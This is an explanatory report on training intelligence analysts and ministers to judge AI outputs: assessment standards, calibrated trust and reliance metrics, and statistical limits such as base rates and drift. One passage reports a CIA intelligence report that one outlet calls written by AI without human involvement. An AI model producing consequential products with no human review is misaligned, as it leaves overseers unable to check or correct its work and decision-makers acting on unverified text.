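# Training intelligence analysts and senior decision-makers to understand the limits of AI models

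## How AI reaches an intelligence assessment and the people who act on it

Intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, translate, sort and summarise what they collect, and lately to help write about it. Ministers, senior officials and commanders then act on assessments based partly on the output. Few of them, or of the analysts who write for them, built the systems or can examine how they work. Training in the limits of AI models should enable both groups to judge when to accept an output, when to check it and when to disregard it. The most relevant analysts are all-source analysts, who combine every available kind of intelligence and open information into one judgement. Senior decision-makers are those whose choices materially affect a national security outcome.

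AI covers two kinds of system. Machine learning systems learn patterns from examples and then do tasks such as labelling images or flagging messages. Generative systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text. An AI-enriched assessment is one that rests partly or wholly on the output of either kind. Often the AI's part is small. For example, if a machine-translated newspaper article only repeats what three human sources have already reported, a bad translation does little harm. An output is load-bearing when the main judgement, or the decision that follows from it, would not stand without that output.

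*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret it for them. When the service hands part of that work to an AI model, it delegates again, and the decision-makers may not know.

### From a minister's question to an answer

Suppose a foreign secretary asks whether a hostile state is preparing to sabotage undersea cables before winter. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified version of the UK process, in which the question passes through tasking, collection, all-source analysis and dissemination. These four functions make up the intelligence cycle, although in practice they all run at once and the people in them talk to each other constantly.

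Tasking turns the question into requirements that specify which ports and ships to watch and whose communications to collect. Earlier AI outputs can influence these choices, even though AI has no obvious place at this stage. If a model has already flagged one fishing fleet, the agencies may point more collection at that fleet. The model then receives more data of the same kind and gives its next predictions higher confidence scores. Hughes and colleagues warn of this feedback loop. The officials who set the requirement are responsible for its scope, whatever prompted it.

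Intelligence agencies are responsible for collection. In the UK, these are MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They can use AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, find vessels in satellite images and filter bulk material down to an amount that people can read. Mistakes at this stage are hard to detect later. Analysts never see an intercept that the filter scored as irrelevant, and a mistranslated verb looks the same as a correct one. Only the agency running the tool is well placed to measure how often such mistakes happen, so it has to take responsibility for measuring them and passing on the figures. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts should expect to see error rates and the origin of the training data. In 2024 the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used.

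Bodies such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which serves the centre of government, carry out all-source analysis. An analyst working on the cable question might use a language model to summarise forty reports, look for contradictions between sources or propose an innocent explanation for the ships' movements. The body that produces the assessment remains responsible for evaluating the AI methods behind it, and the analyst must allow for their limitations when reaching a judgement. This applies even if the AI was used at the collection stage, so analysts answer for tools that they did not choose and may never have seen. This heavy responsibility is much of the case for training analysts.

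At dissemination, the foreign secretary receives a short written product. Most of the officials Hughes and colleagues consulted thought it would seldom need more about AI than a statement that the analysts had used it. AI could also be used again at this stage. One interviewee imagined a system that selects and summarises intelligence to suit each reader. If such a system shortened the cable assessment after the analyst had signed it off, the foreign secretary, who answers for the decision, would be reading words that nobody in the assessment body had checked.

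### How analysts state their doubt

Ministers also have a duty to understand the limits of intelligence, and that duty dates from the Iraq war. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction found that several key judgements of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior UK assessment body, had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The review called on analysts to separate confirmed fact from interpretation and from speculation. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, said that decision-makers, in turn, must fully understand how robust the evidence is. The government responded to Butler by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the post dates from 2005, and its holder now heads a profession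 of more than 1,700 analysts.

PHIA maintains the Probability Yardstick, a fixed vocabulary for how likely something is. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) divides the scale into seven ranges and gives each a term, though oddly none covers an exactly even chance. Analysts write "highly likely" rather than "85%" because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a number would look more precise than it is. The ranges have gaps between them, which saves analysts from arguing over whether a judgement sits at 76% or 79%.

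Analytical confidence ratings are separate from likelihood and describe how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. Analysts choose High, Moderate or Low after assessing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. An analyst might judge sabotage "highly likely" but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single new source and the next report could overturn it.

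US analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must follow nine rules of tradecraft. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and weigh alternative explanations. They may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Agency heads must ensure that analysts are trained in the standards every year. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) found that analysts seldom used explicit confidence levels before the controversy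 over a 2002 study of Iraqi weapons, that their use has been inconsistent, and that guidance often came only after something had gone wrong.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
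| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Neither the UK guidance nor Directive 203 mentions AI. A separate US directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505*, required the head of each agency to appoint a chief AI officer but left bias in analysis to Directive 203. Analysts therefore have to fit machine outputs awkwardly into a scheme designed for human reporting. For example, a ship-tracking model might give a vessel's behaviour a score of 0.9 for "suspicious loitering". The score measures how closely the vessel's track resembles tracks that somebody once labelled suspicious. A hurried reader could mistake it for the probability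 that a state is planning sabotage, or for an analyst's confidence in that judgement.

### The CETaS study and its six recommendations

The JIO and GCHQ commissioned research on this difficulty. Hughes and colleagues published the study in April 2024 through the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers examined how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence to strategic decision-makers, and what education and oversight both sides would need. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation, in which 16 senior officials worked through a fictional threat to an election using invented outputs from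 a plausible machine learning classifier. The officials scrutinised the AI material much more than they usually would other sources.

This is the closest public evidence on how senior British officials handle AI in an assessment, and it is thin. Sixteen people discussed one scenario, in one room, under observation, and the researchers themselves caution that participants may have behaved differently because of it. No comparison group saw the same intelligence without the AI label. The study also left out tactical decisions, intelligence from allies, and deliberate attacks on the AI systems. Its recommendations are best read as the considered view of well-placed people; the researchers did not test any of them:

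1. PHIA should write guidance on how to word AI-related uncertainty, and on when an assessment needs to mention AI at all.
2. Assessment bodies should present technical detail in layers, with a final product that any reader can follow and more detail on request.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should carry out a training-needs analysis for all-source analysts, comparing what the job requires with what they can do, and then develop training with the assessment bodies.
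4. Decision-makers and their staff should have the offer of training, including basic briefings on how AI works and how organisations test it.
5. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat should coordinate short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions in which AI-enriched intelligence is load-bearing.
6. The government should develop a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, while each organisation tests its own systems on its own problems.

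The stated purpose of the recommended training for decision-makers is to build their trust, but more trust helps only where the system has proved reliable.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this the UK has done since. The government does not appear to have published a response. In March 2025, eleven months after the study, PHIA published guidance on explaining uncertainty that does not mention AI, although new wording on AI would naturally belong there. The Common Analytical Standards that PHIA (2025) issued on the same day do not mention AI either. Under those standards, analysts should record the methods they use and may refer to them in the product. On a plain reading, an analyst who relies on a language model should note it in the audit trail but may leave it out of what the minister sees. None of this proves inaction, since working guidance on AI could well be classified.

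### How far agencies had gone by late 2026

When CETaS published, many managers were still restricting generative AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (September 2024), a joint report by the American policy institute SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, found that managers of analysts in both countries had banned the technology or severely limited its use. They worried about technical flaws and unclear legal guidance, and some doubted that the tools added anything to an expert analyst's work.

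In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports his plan to build AI assistants into the agency's analytic platforms, where they will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He insisted that the assistants would not do analysts' thinking for them. But drafting a key judgement includes choosing between "likely" and "very likely", so an analyst who works from an AI draft starts with the model's choice of word rather than a blank page. The agency also wants to use several suppliers, so analysts will probably work with models that have different weaknesses.

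Accounts of that first AI-generated report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the work of AI with no human involvement. GovExec's report of the speech does not make that claim, and does not say who reviewed the text before it went out. Directive 203 has no exception for machine authors, so someone had to be accountable for the report.

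The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued for buying technology faster in a speech on 30 June 2026. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment, and by then the product was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in that time. The prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), includes the line "We're going to take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go." Ratcliffe also promised to train officers on the new tools and said that good intelligence would always need human judgement. The speech covers the security of new products but not how the agency finds out whether an AI tool is accurate.

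Writers in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about what should come first. They speak for themselves, not for the agency. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing the intelligence cycle with teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyse and disseminate at the same time. Officers would first supervise AI and verify its outputs, then work alongside it, and eventually concentrate on oversight, ethics and the final decision. The three writers, all from the CIA's digital directorate, concede that the plan depends on substantial further advances in AI.

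Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, is more worried. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff argues that generative AI influences analysts before they reach a conclusion, by shaping how they frame the problem and which options come to mind. Tradecraft rules offer no method for validating a machine-sourced judgement or auditing AI's influence on a human one. Pfaff asks for products that separate AI contributions from human ones, for audit logs and reviews after mistakes, and for training in AI's limitations. Pfaff also argues that junior analysts learn judgement by going back and forth with mentors, and that they have fewer chances to do this when a model supplies a fluent draft. Like *Emergent Intelligence*, the article is an argument and presents no new data.

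Much less is public about Britain. CETaS left the maturity of AI use out of its study because the report was unclassified. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International says it is likely that UK agencies use AI for summarising, translation, sentiment analysis and profiling, among other tasks. Outsiders can't be more certain because, as the group notes in a companion piece, the agencies do this work almost entirely in secret.

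### Missed warnings and untested tools

The argument for adopting AI quickly is that agencies will otherwise miss relevant information. UK standards require assessments to draw on all available relevant information. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI can find patterns in volumes of data that no team of analysts could read, leaving it unused breaches the standard. One of their interviewees spoke of a risk of "intelligence failure". In the study's foreword, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ wrote that the agencies risk being overwhelmed by data without AI. Grunspan and colleagues add that adversaries less attached to old methods will not wait to adopt it.

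Hughes and colleagues apply the argument from comprehensive coverage only to AI that people can demonstrate to be better than the alternatives, and demonstrating that takes testing. An untested tool can itself cause a missed warning. Suppose the filter in the cable example learned from past incidents that all involved trawlers, and this time the hostile state sends a research vessel. The filter puts trawlers at the top of the queue, and the analysts never reach the research vessel. Correcting course, as Ratcliffe proposes, works well for false alarms, because somebody investigates them and finds nothing. But an omission gives no such signal, so the agency learns of it only after the cable is cut, if it ever traces the failure back to the filter.

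Testing everything first also has drawbacks. Checking AI outputs by hand can use up the time the tool saved, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and by the time a three-year approval process ends, nobody uses the model it assessed. A sensible rule would depend on what the output does. Where AI adds leads that an analyst can open and read in the original, early use risks little beyond wasted hours. Where it discards material unseen, or supplies something the assessment depends on, testing ought to come first. Participants in the CETaS research took a similar view. They saw a use for opaque systems early in the process, but expected corroboration from reporting that people can interpret before such an output informed a high-stakes decision. Applying any such rule requires analysts to know which sort of output they are looking at, but once a report has been through transcription, translation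 and a filter, they may not know that a model was involved.

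## What justified trust is and how to measure it

An analyst who knows that a model was involved still has to decide what to do with its output. That decision should depend on the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on a given task with a given kind of material. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks, changes or rejects an output. These three don't always match, and training goes wrong when it raises trust and assumes that the system is reliable and that people will rely on it appropriately.

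### Trust that depends on reliability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because nothing better is available. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, and people who are sure of their own skill and doubtful of the machine tend to do the job by hand.

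Their review describes failures caused by too much trust and by too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See use three terms to describe the fit between trust and capability. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. (Forecasters use the word differently, for the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right.) Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes a good system from a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An analyst who trusts a translation tool equally on French newspapers and on intercepted calls in a rare dialect has low specificity,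 even if the average level of trust is about right.

Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In the paper's example, a user trusts a tool because its interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user's trust would not change. The paper proposes measuring trust, altering the system's reliability, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

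Justified trust is trust based on evidence of how reliable a system is at a given task, so that reliance rises and falls with reliability. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of such evidence. A user with enough expertise may follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches good reasoning on the subject. The other source is external: an expert's opinion, the system's record in use, or its results on a test set. A minister will nearly always depend on external evidence, which is only as good as the resemblance between the cases tested and the cases to come. For example, good results on summer traffic in the Baltic are weak evidence that a ship classifier will be reliable in the North Atlantic in January.

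### Why "build trust" is a poor goal for training

Hughes and colleagues wanted training to build decision-makers' trust in AI. The officials in their tabletop exercise gave the AI outputs unusual scrutiny, which could mean they trusted AI too little. But the outputs were invented, so there was no performance record for judging whether the officials were too suspicious or about right.

The problem with the goal is that trust can increase without the tool becoming any more trustworthy. Lee and See collected studies in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout did the same for an interface. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A course with a confident instructor and a few well-chosen demonstrations could likewise raise trust scores whether or not the tool was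 any good.

Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." For training, they suggest teaching operators how reliable the system should be, what governs its behaviour, what its makers intended it for, and how circumstances change its performance. Somebody has to establish all of that before an instructor can teach it, so testing comes first. If the tests show that a tool beats the alternative and analysts still ignore it, raising their trust is a sensible aim. Without the tests, nobody can know whether more trust would be an improvement.

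### Four outcomes when analyst and AI disagree

Reliance is easiest to study when a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this sequence and excludes every case in which the AI agrees with the first answer, because an analyst who then keeps that answer may have relied on the AI or ignored it. The remaining cases have four possible outcomes.

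| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice followed: a mistake corrected | Right advice rejected: the error behind algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: the error behind automation bias | Wrong advice rejected: a good answer kept |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have caught the error. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right and better than the alternative. Because both are tendencies, a single case in one cell of the table does not establish either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that automation bias also includes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The table does not capture these errors because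 they leave the analyst with no advice to accept or reject, for example when a filter discards an intercept.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a more basic objection to judging reliance by how each case turned out, which is that people decide before they know the answer. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 disagreements with an analyst, and nothing in the material distinguishes the five errors, the analyst's best policy is to follow the tool every time. That policy will still produce five entries under "wrong advice followed". Calling those entries over-reliance would be unfair to the analyst and might lead a manager to prescribe training that makes results worse.

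Schemmer and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that where errors are random, people should always follow whichever is better on average, the person or the machine. A person can do better by judging case by case only when errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a recognisable pattern. If a tool confuses trawlers with research vessels in rough seas, for example, an analyst can learn to expect that error. Training in the limits of AI can therefore help only to the extent that a tool's errors have patterns and somebody has found them.

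Kahn and colleagues argue that aversion to automation can do as much harm as automation bias, which gets most of the attention in discussions of military AI. Their example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their reading, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. They cover the case in one sentence and cite an earlier publication by Kahn, not the official investigation.

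Whether the *Vincennes* is a case of algorithm aversion depends on what Aegis displayed. If it showed a classification and the crew overrode it, they rejected correct advice. If it showed measurements, such as height and transponder signals, and the crew misread them or passed them on wrongly, they rejected no advice, and greater trust in the system would not have saved the aircraft. An instructor who wants to use the case should first establish from the investigation which of these happened. Until then, it is a possible example of algorithm aversion and a poor basis for telling officers to trust their machines.

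### Three teams and two measures

Schemmer and colleagues reduce the four outcomes to two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of right advice that people follow when it contradicts their first answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that people reject when their first answer was right.

A perfect team would score 100% on both measures. The definitions are simple for yes-or-no questions, because whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. With more possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out.

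Suppose a tool uses ship-tracking data to indicate whether a vessel slowed down over a cable. Analysts give their own answer, see the tool's, and then decide. The tool's answer differs from the analyst's on 100 vessels, and the tool is right on 70 of them. Team A always follows the tool. Team B follows it 60 times and chooses those cases fairly well. Team C also follows it 60 times, but chooses the cases at random.

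| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 70 | 54 | 42 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Times the team followed the AI | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 77% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Correct final answers | 70 | 78 | 54 |

Teams B and C have the same average reliance but finish 24 points apart, so average reliance cannot be the measure of justified trust. The gap could be even wider, because a team that followed the tool 60 times could score anywhere from 30 to 90, depending on which 60 cases it picked. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) similarly shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere between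 33.3% and 100%.

Guo and colleagues split a team's shortfall into reliance loss and discrimination loss. For simplicity, assume that the tracking data always contained enough for an ideal reader to tell which answer was right, so that a score of 100 was attainable. An ideal reader limited to following the tool 60 times would score 90. Teams B and C therefore both lose 10 points by following it too seldom, which is reliance loss. Team B loses another 12 points, and team C another 36, by following it on the wrong occasions, which is discrimination loss. Team C needs help choosing when to follow the tool. In real work the highest attainable score is below 100, because some errors can't be detected from the data.

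The choice of baseline also matters. The analysts' first answers were right on 30 of these vessels and team C's final answers were right on 54, so an agency that compared team C with unaided analysts might declare the tool a success. The tool alone would have been right on 70. Guo and colleagues use the better of the two, person or machine, as the baseline, and only team B beats it. If team C cannot learn to tell good advice from bad, it would do better to copy team A.

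Suppose the tool deteriorates, perhaps because crews have begun to falsify their ships' signals, until it is right in only 40 of 100 disagreements. If team B can still recognise good and bad advice at the same rates, it will follow the tool about 43 times instead of 60 and score about 79. Team A still follows it 100 times and drops to 40, while team C still follows it 60 times and scores 48. Only team B changes how often it follows the tool. This is the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, except that it measures reliance instead of trust.

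The same arithmetic shows the effect of a course that only builds trust. Suppose the course persuades team C to follow the tool 80 times instead of 60, still at random. The team's score rises from 54 to 62 with the original tool, but falls from 48 to 44 with the deteriorated one.

### What the usual measures miss

*Questionnaires.* *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice by what people did, and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people rely on the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI, and showed some of them which words had influenced it. When the AI correctly contradicted their judgement, people who saw those words followed its advice 39% of the time, against 30% for the rest, a difference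 on the edge of statistical significance. Yet the two groups' average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with questions from a law school admission test. People who saw the AI's explanation of its answer got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who saw an expert's explanation and 47.0% for those who saw the AI's probabilities. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, but with 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a separate study of visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

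Trust ratings give some indication of how much people rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Following advice more often also doesn't mean following the right advice. A course evaluation that asks participants how much they now trust AI therefore measures their attitudes, which may be worth knowing, but gives very little evidence of whether they will rely on AI appropriately in their next assessment.

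*Switching and agreement rates.* Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people switched to the AI's answer, and eight reported how often their final answer matched it. These figures are easy to collect from computer logs, so managers will be tempted to use them. But Teams B and C both have a switching rate of 60%, so that rate can't distinguish them. Agreement rates are worse, because they also count cases where the analyst and the AI agreed from the start.

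*Accuracy.* Sixteen of the experiments reported the share of correct final answers. An agency ultimately cares about this figure, but it mixes the tool's skill with the team's. Team A's 70 is the tool's own score, so it doesn't reveal that the team cannot catch an error. Easy cases also hide differences. If we add 400 vessels on which analyst and tool agree, 380 of them correctly, team B's accuracy becomes 91.6% and team C's 86.8%, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to less than five. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although a missed sabotage attempt may do far more harm than a wasted patrol. Guo and colleagues avoid this by scoring decisions according to their consequences, which requires someone to decide in advance how much worse one error is than the other.

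Combined scores for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Raees and Papangelis define it as a share of all disagreements, which gives team B a rate of 6%. As a share of wrong advice, the same six mistakes come to 20%. Anyone comparing two tools or two courses needs to know which denominator each rate uses.

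Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance side by side avoids most of these problems. Both measures require questions with known answers and a first answer that the analyst records before seeing the AI's, which is impossible for an analyst who starts from an AI draft. They also require enough AI errors. Team B's 80% is based on 30 pieces of wrong advice, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Better tools make fewer mistakes, so it takes longer to find out whether analysts would notice one.

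The measures also do not fully apply to generative AI. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the research concerns classification, where people accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong. An analyst working on a model's summary may instead keep two sentences, soften another and delete the rest. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, many doing tasks outside their expertise, so the typical scores in this literature do not indicate how well trained analysts would do.

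Ministers fit the scheme least well, since they seldom answer a question themselves before seeing an AI's answer. They may also make mistakes even when everyone below them has relied on AI sensibly. This can happen because assumptions and doubts drop out as an analysis passes from person to person. Hill (2026) calls this qualification attrition in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a theoretical article with no data. Suppose the analyst's draft notes that nobody has tested the ship classifier on research vessels, but the summary for the foreign secretary leaves this out. The analyst could score very well on both measures, and the foreign secretary would still not know that the classifier behind the warning about the cables was untested on research vessels.

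## The model limitations that a course has to teach

Some of the error patterns that analysts can learn to catch occur in any system that learns from data, and analysts will still face them in ten years. Others are specific to one model or version, and a course that doesn't distinguish the two kinds will soon be teaching faults that no longer exist.

### What current models can do

The best language models of late 2026 are extremely capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and computer-verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test of scientific research workflows, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the model-testing firm Artificial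 Analysis. An instructor who still says that language models can't do arithmetic is out of date. On the elementary maths and symbol problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra met a demanding standard of consistency 98% of the time.

Analysts may not have access to these models, though. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met the same standard only 47% of the time, and slow approval can leave a classified network with an older or smaller model. So an analyst should find out which model and version the tool runs on before learning any list of weaknesses.

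### Outputs that an analyst could reproduce

How an analyst can check an output depends on the kind of output. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), a primer for all-source analysts, distinguishes two kinds. AI-facilitated outputs come from tasks that analysts could do themselves with enough time, such as sorting messages or summarising reports. AI-generated outputs come from patterns in data that no analyst could have found unaided. For example, a model might use thousands of faint statistical traces to estimate that one organisation runs a set of apparently unrelated accounts.

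Analysts can check a facilitated output by redoing a sample by hand and comparing the results. A generated output has no handmade version to compare against, so they have to ask whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resembles the current material, and what the output represents. Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) concludes that analysts need only modest extra training for facilitated outputs, and that a procedure requiring them to check a sample may often be enough.

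That conclusion is a little optimistic. People may not check a translation even when they could, and an analyst who doesn't know the language can't. One document can also contain both kinds of output, and Ellison acknowledges that tools often combine them. A model's summary of forty reports is easy to compare with the reports, but its closing remark that the pattern suggests preparation for sabotage is much harder to check. Nobody can redo a generated output by hand, but an agency can test the tool on cases with known answers. Both papers are arguments, and neither tests whether analysts who learn the distinction make better judgements.

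### What a machine learning "prediction" depends on

Ellison objects to the word "prediction" for what machine learning produces. The output is a statistical estimate from patterns in existing data, and it may concern the past or present as easily as the future. Take a notional model that learns from ten years of ship tracks to estimate which vessels will loiter over undersea cables. In Ellison's account, its estimates have three dependencies:

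- The data must contain the relevant pattern, and enough cases to detect it. Six known incidents would probably be too few.
- The people who use the estimates must know enough about shipping to tell a meaningful pattern from a meaningless one.
- The pattern must appear again in comparable data that somebody collected in a similar way.

Even if all three hold, Ellison gives five limitations:

1. The estimate will be more accurate for the average of a group than for any one member. The model may be good at estimating how many trawlers in a fleet will loiter and poor at saying which.
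2. It may not hold for the wider population unless the sample represents that population. Tracks from ships that broadcast their positions reveal little about ships that switch their transmitters off.
3. It does not show what causes what. Ships that call at a certain port may loiter more often, but this does not show that anyone there gives them orders.
4. It will rarely be accurate about the future, and only if outside changes do not disturb the processes that produced the data.
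5. An event that matches the estimate does not prove the model right. The match could be luck, or people may have acted on the warning and changed what happened.

Hughes and colleagues observed that senior British officials trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes, and the third limitation supports that instinct. The fifth is a problem for anyone who runs a warning system. If the navy sends a patrol and no sabotage follows, either the patrol deterred it or nobody had planned any. A long record of estimates, scored against what happened, is still far better evidence than one striking success.

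### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a classifier searches 100,000 social media accounts for those run by a hostile state, of which there are 1,000. It flags 90% of these targets (its recall) and 5% of the innocent accounts (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

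Of the 5,850 accounts the tool flags, 900 are hostile and the rest are innocent, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%. The classifier is working normally, but innocent accounts outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the innocent accounts produces more flags than a high success rate among the hostile ones.

A supplier could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 accounts correctly. But a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Precision is more informative, but it changes with the base rate, meaning how common the target is in the material searched. Here is the same tool on four different sets of 100,000 accounts:

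| Hostile accounts in the set | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

If the developers tested the tool on a set in which half the items were hostile, they would report the figure in the top row. An analyst should therefore ask how often the tool is right when it flags something in material like their own, and how many genuine cases it misses.

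A precision of 15% is useful for some purposes. An analyst who reads the 5,850 flagged accounts will find 900 hostile ones without reading the other 94,150. But a flag is weak evidence against any single account, and publishing the list as a map of the network would be reckless.

In practice, nobody knows that there are 1,000 hostile accounts. The agency can estimate precision by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. If about 30 out of 200 prove hostile, precision is near 15%. Recall is much harder to measure because only about one in 940 unflagged accounts is hostile, so checking 200 of the unflagged accounts would most likely find none.

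### Material that has changed since training

A model learns patterns from the material that exists when its developers train it, and it keeps applying them even if the world changes. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data. That figure doesn't measure how much the models got worse, so an agency can't use it to predict how fast its own tool will decline.

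The decline can be hard to notice. Suppose the hostile state's operators start writing their posts with a language model, and the account classifier's recall drops from 90% to 50%. It now flags 500 hostile accounts and the same 4,950 innocent ones. The daily list gets only 7% shorter, while the number of hostile accounts it misses rises from 100 to 500.

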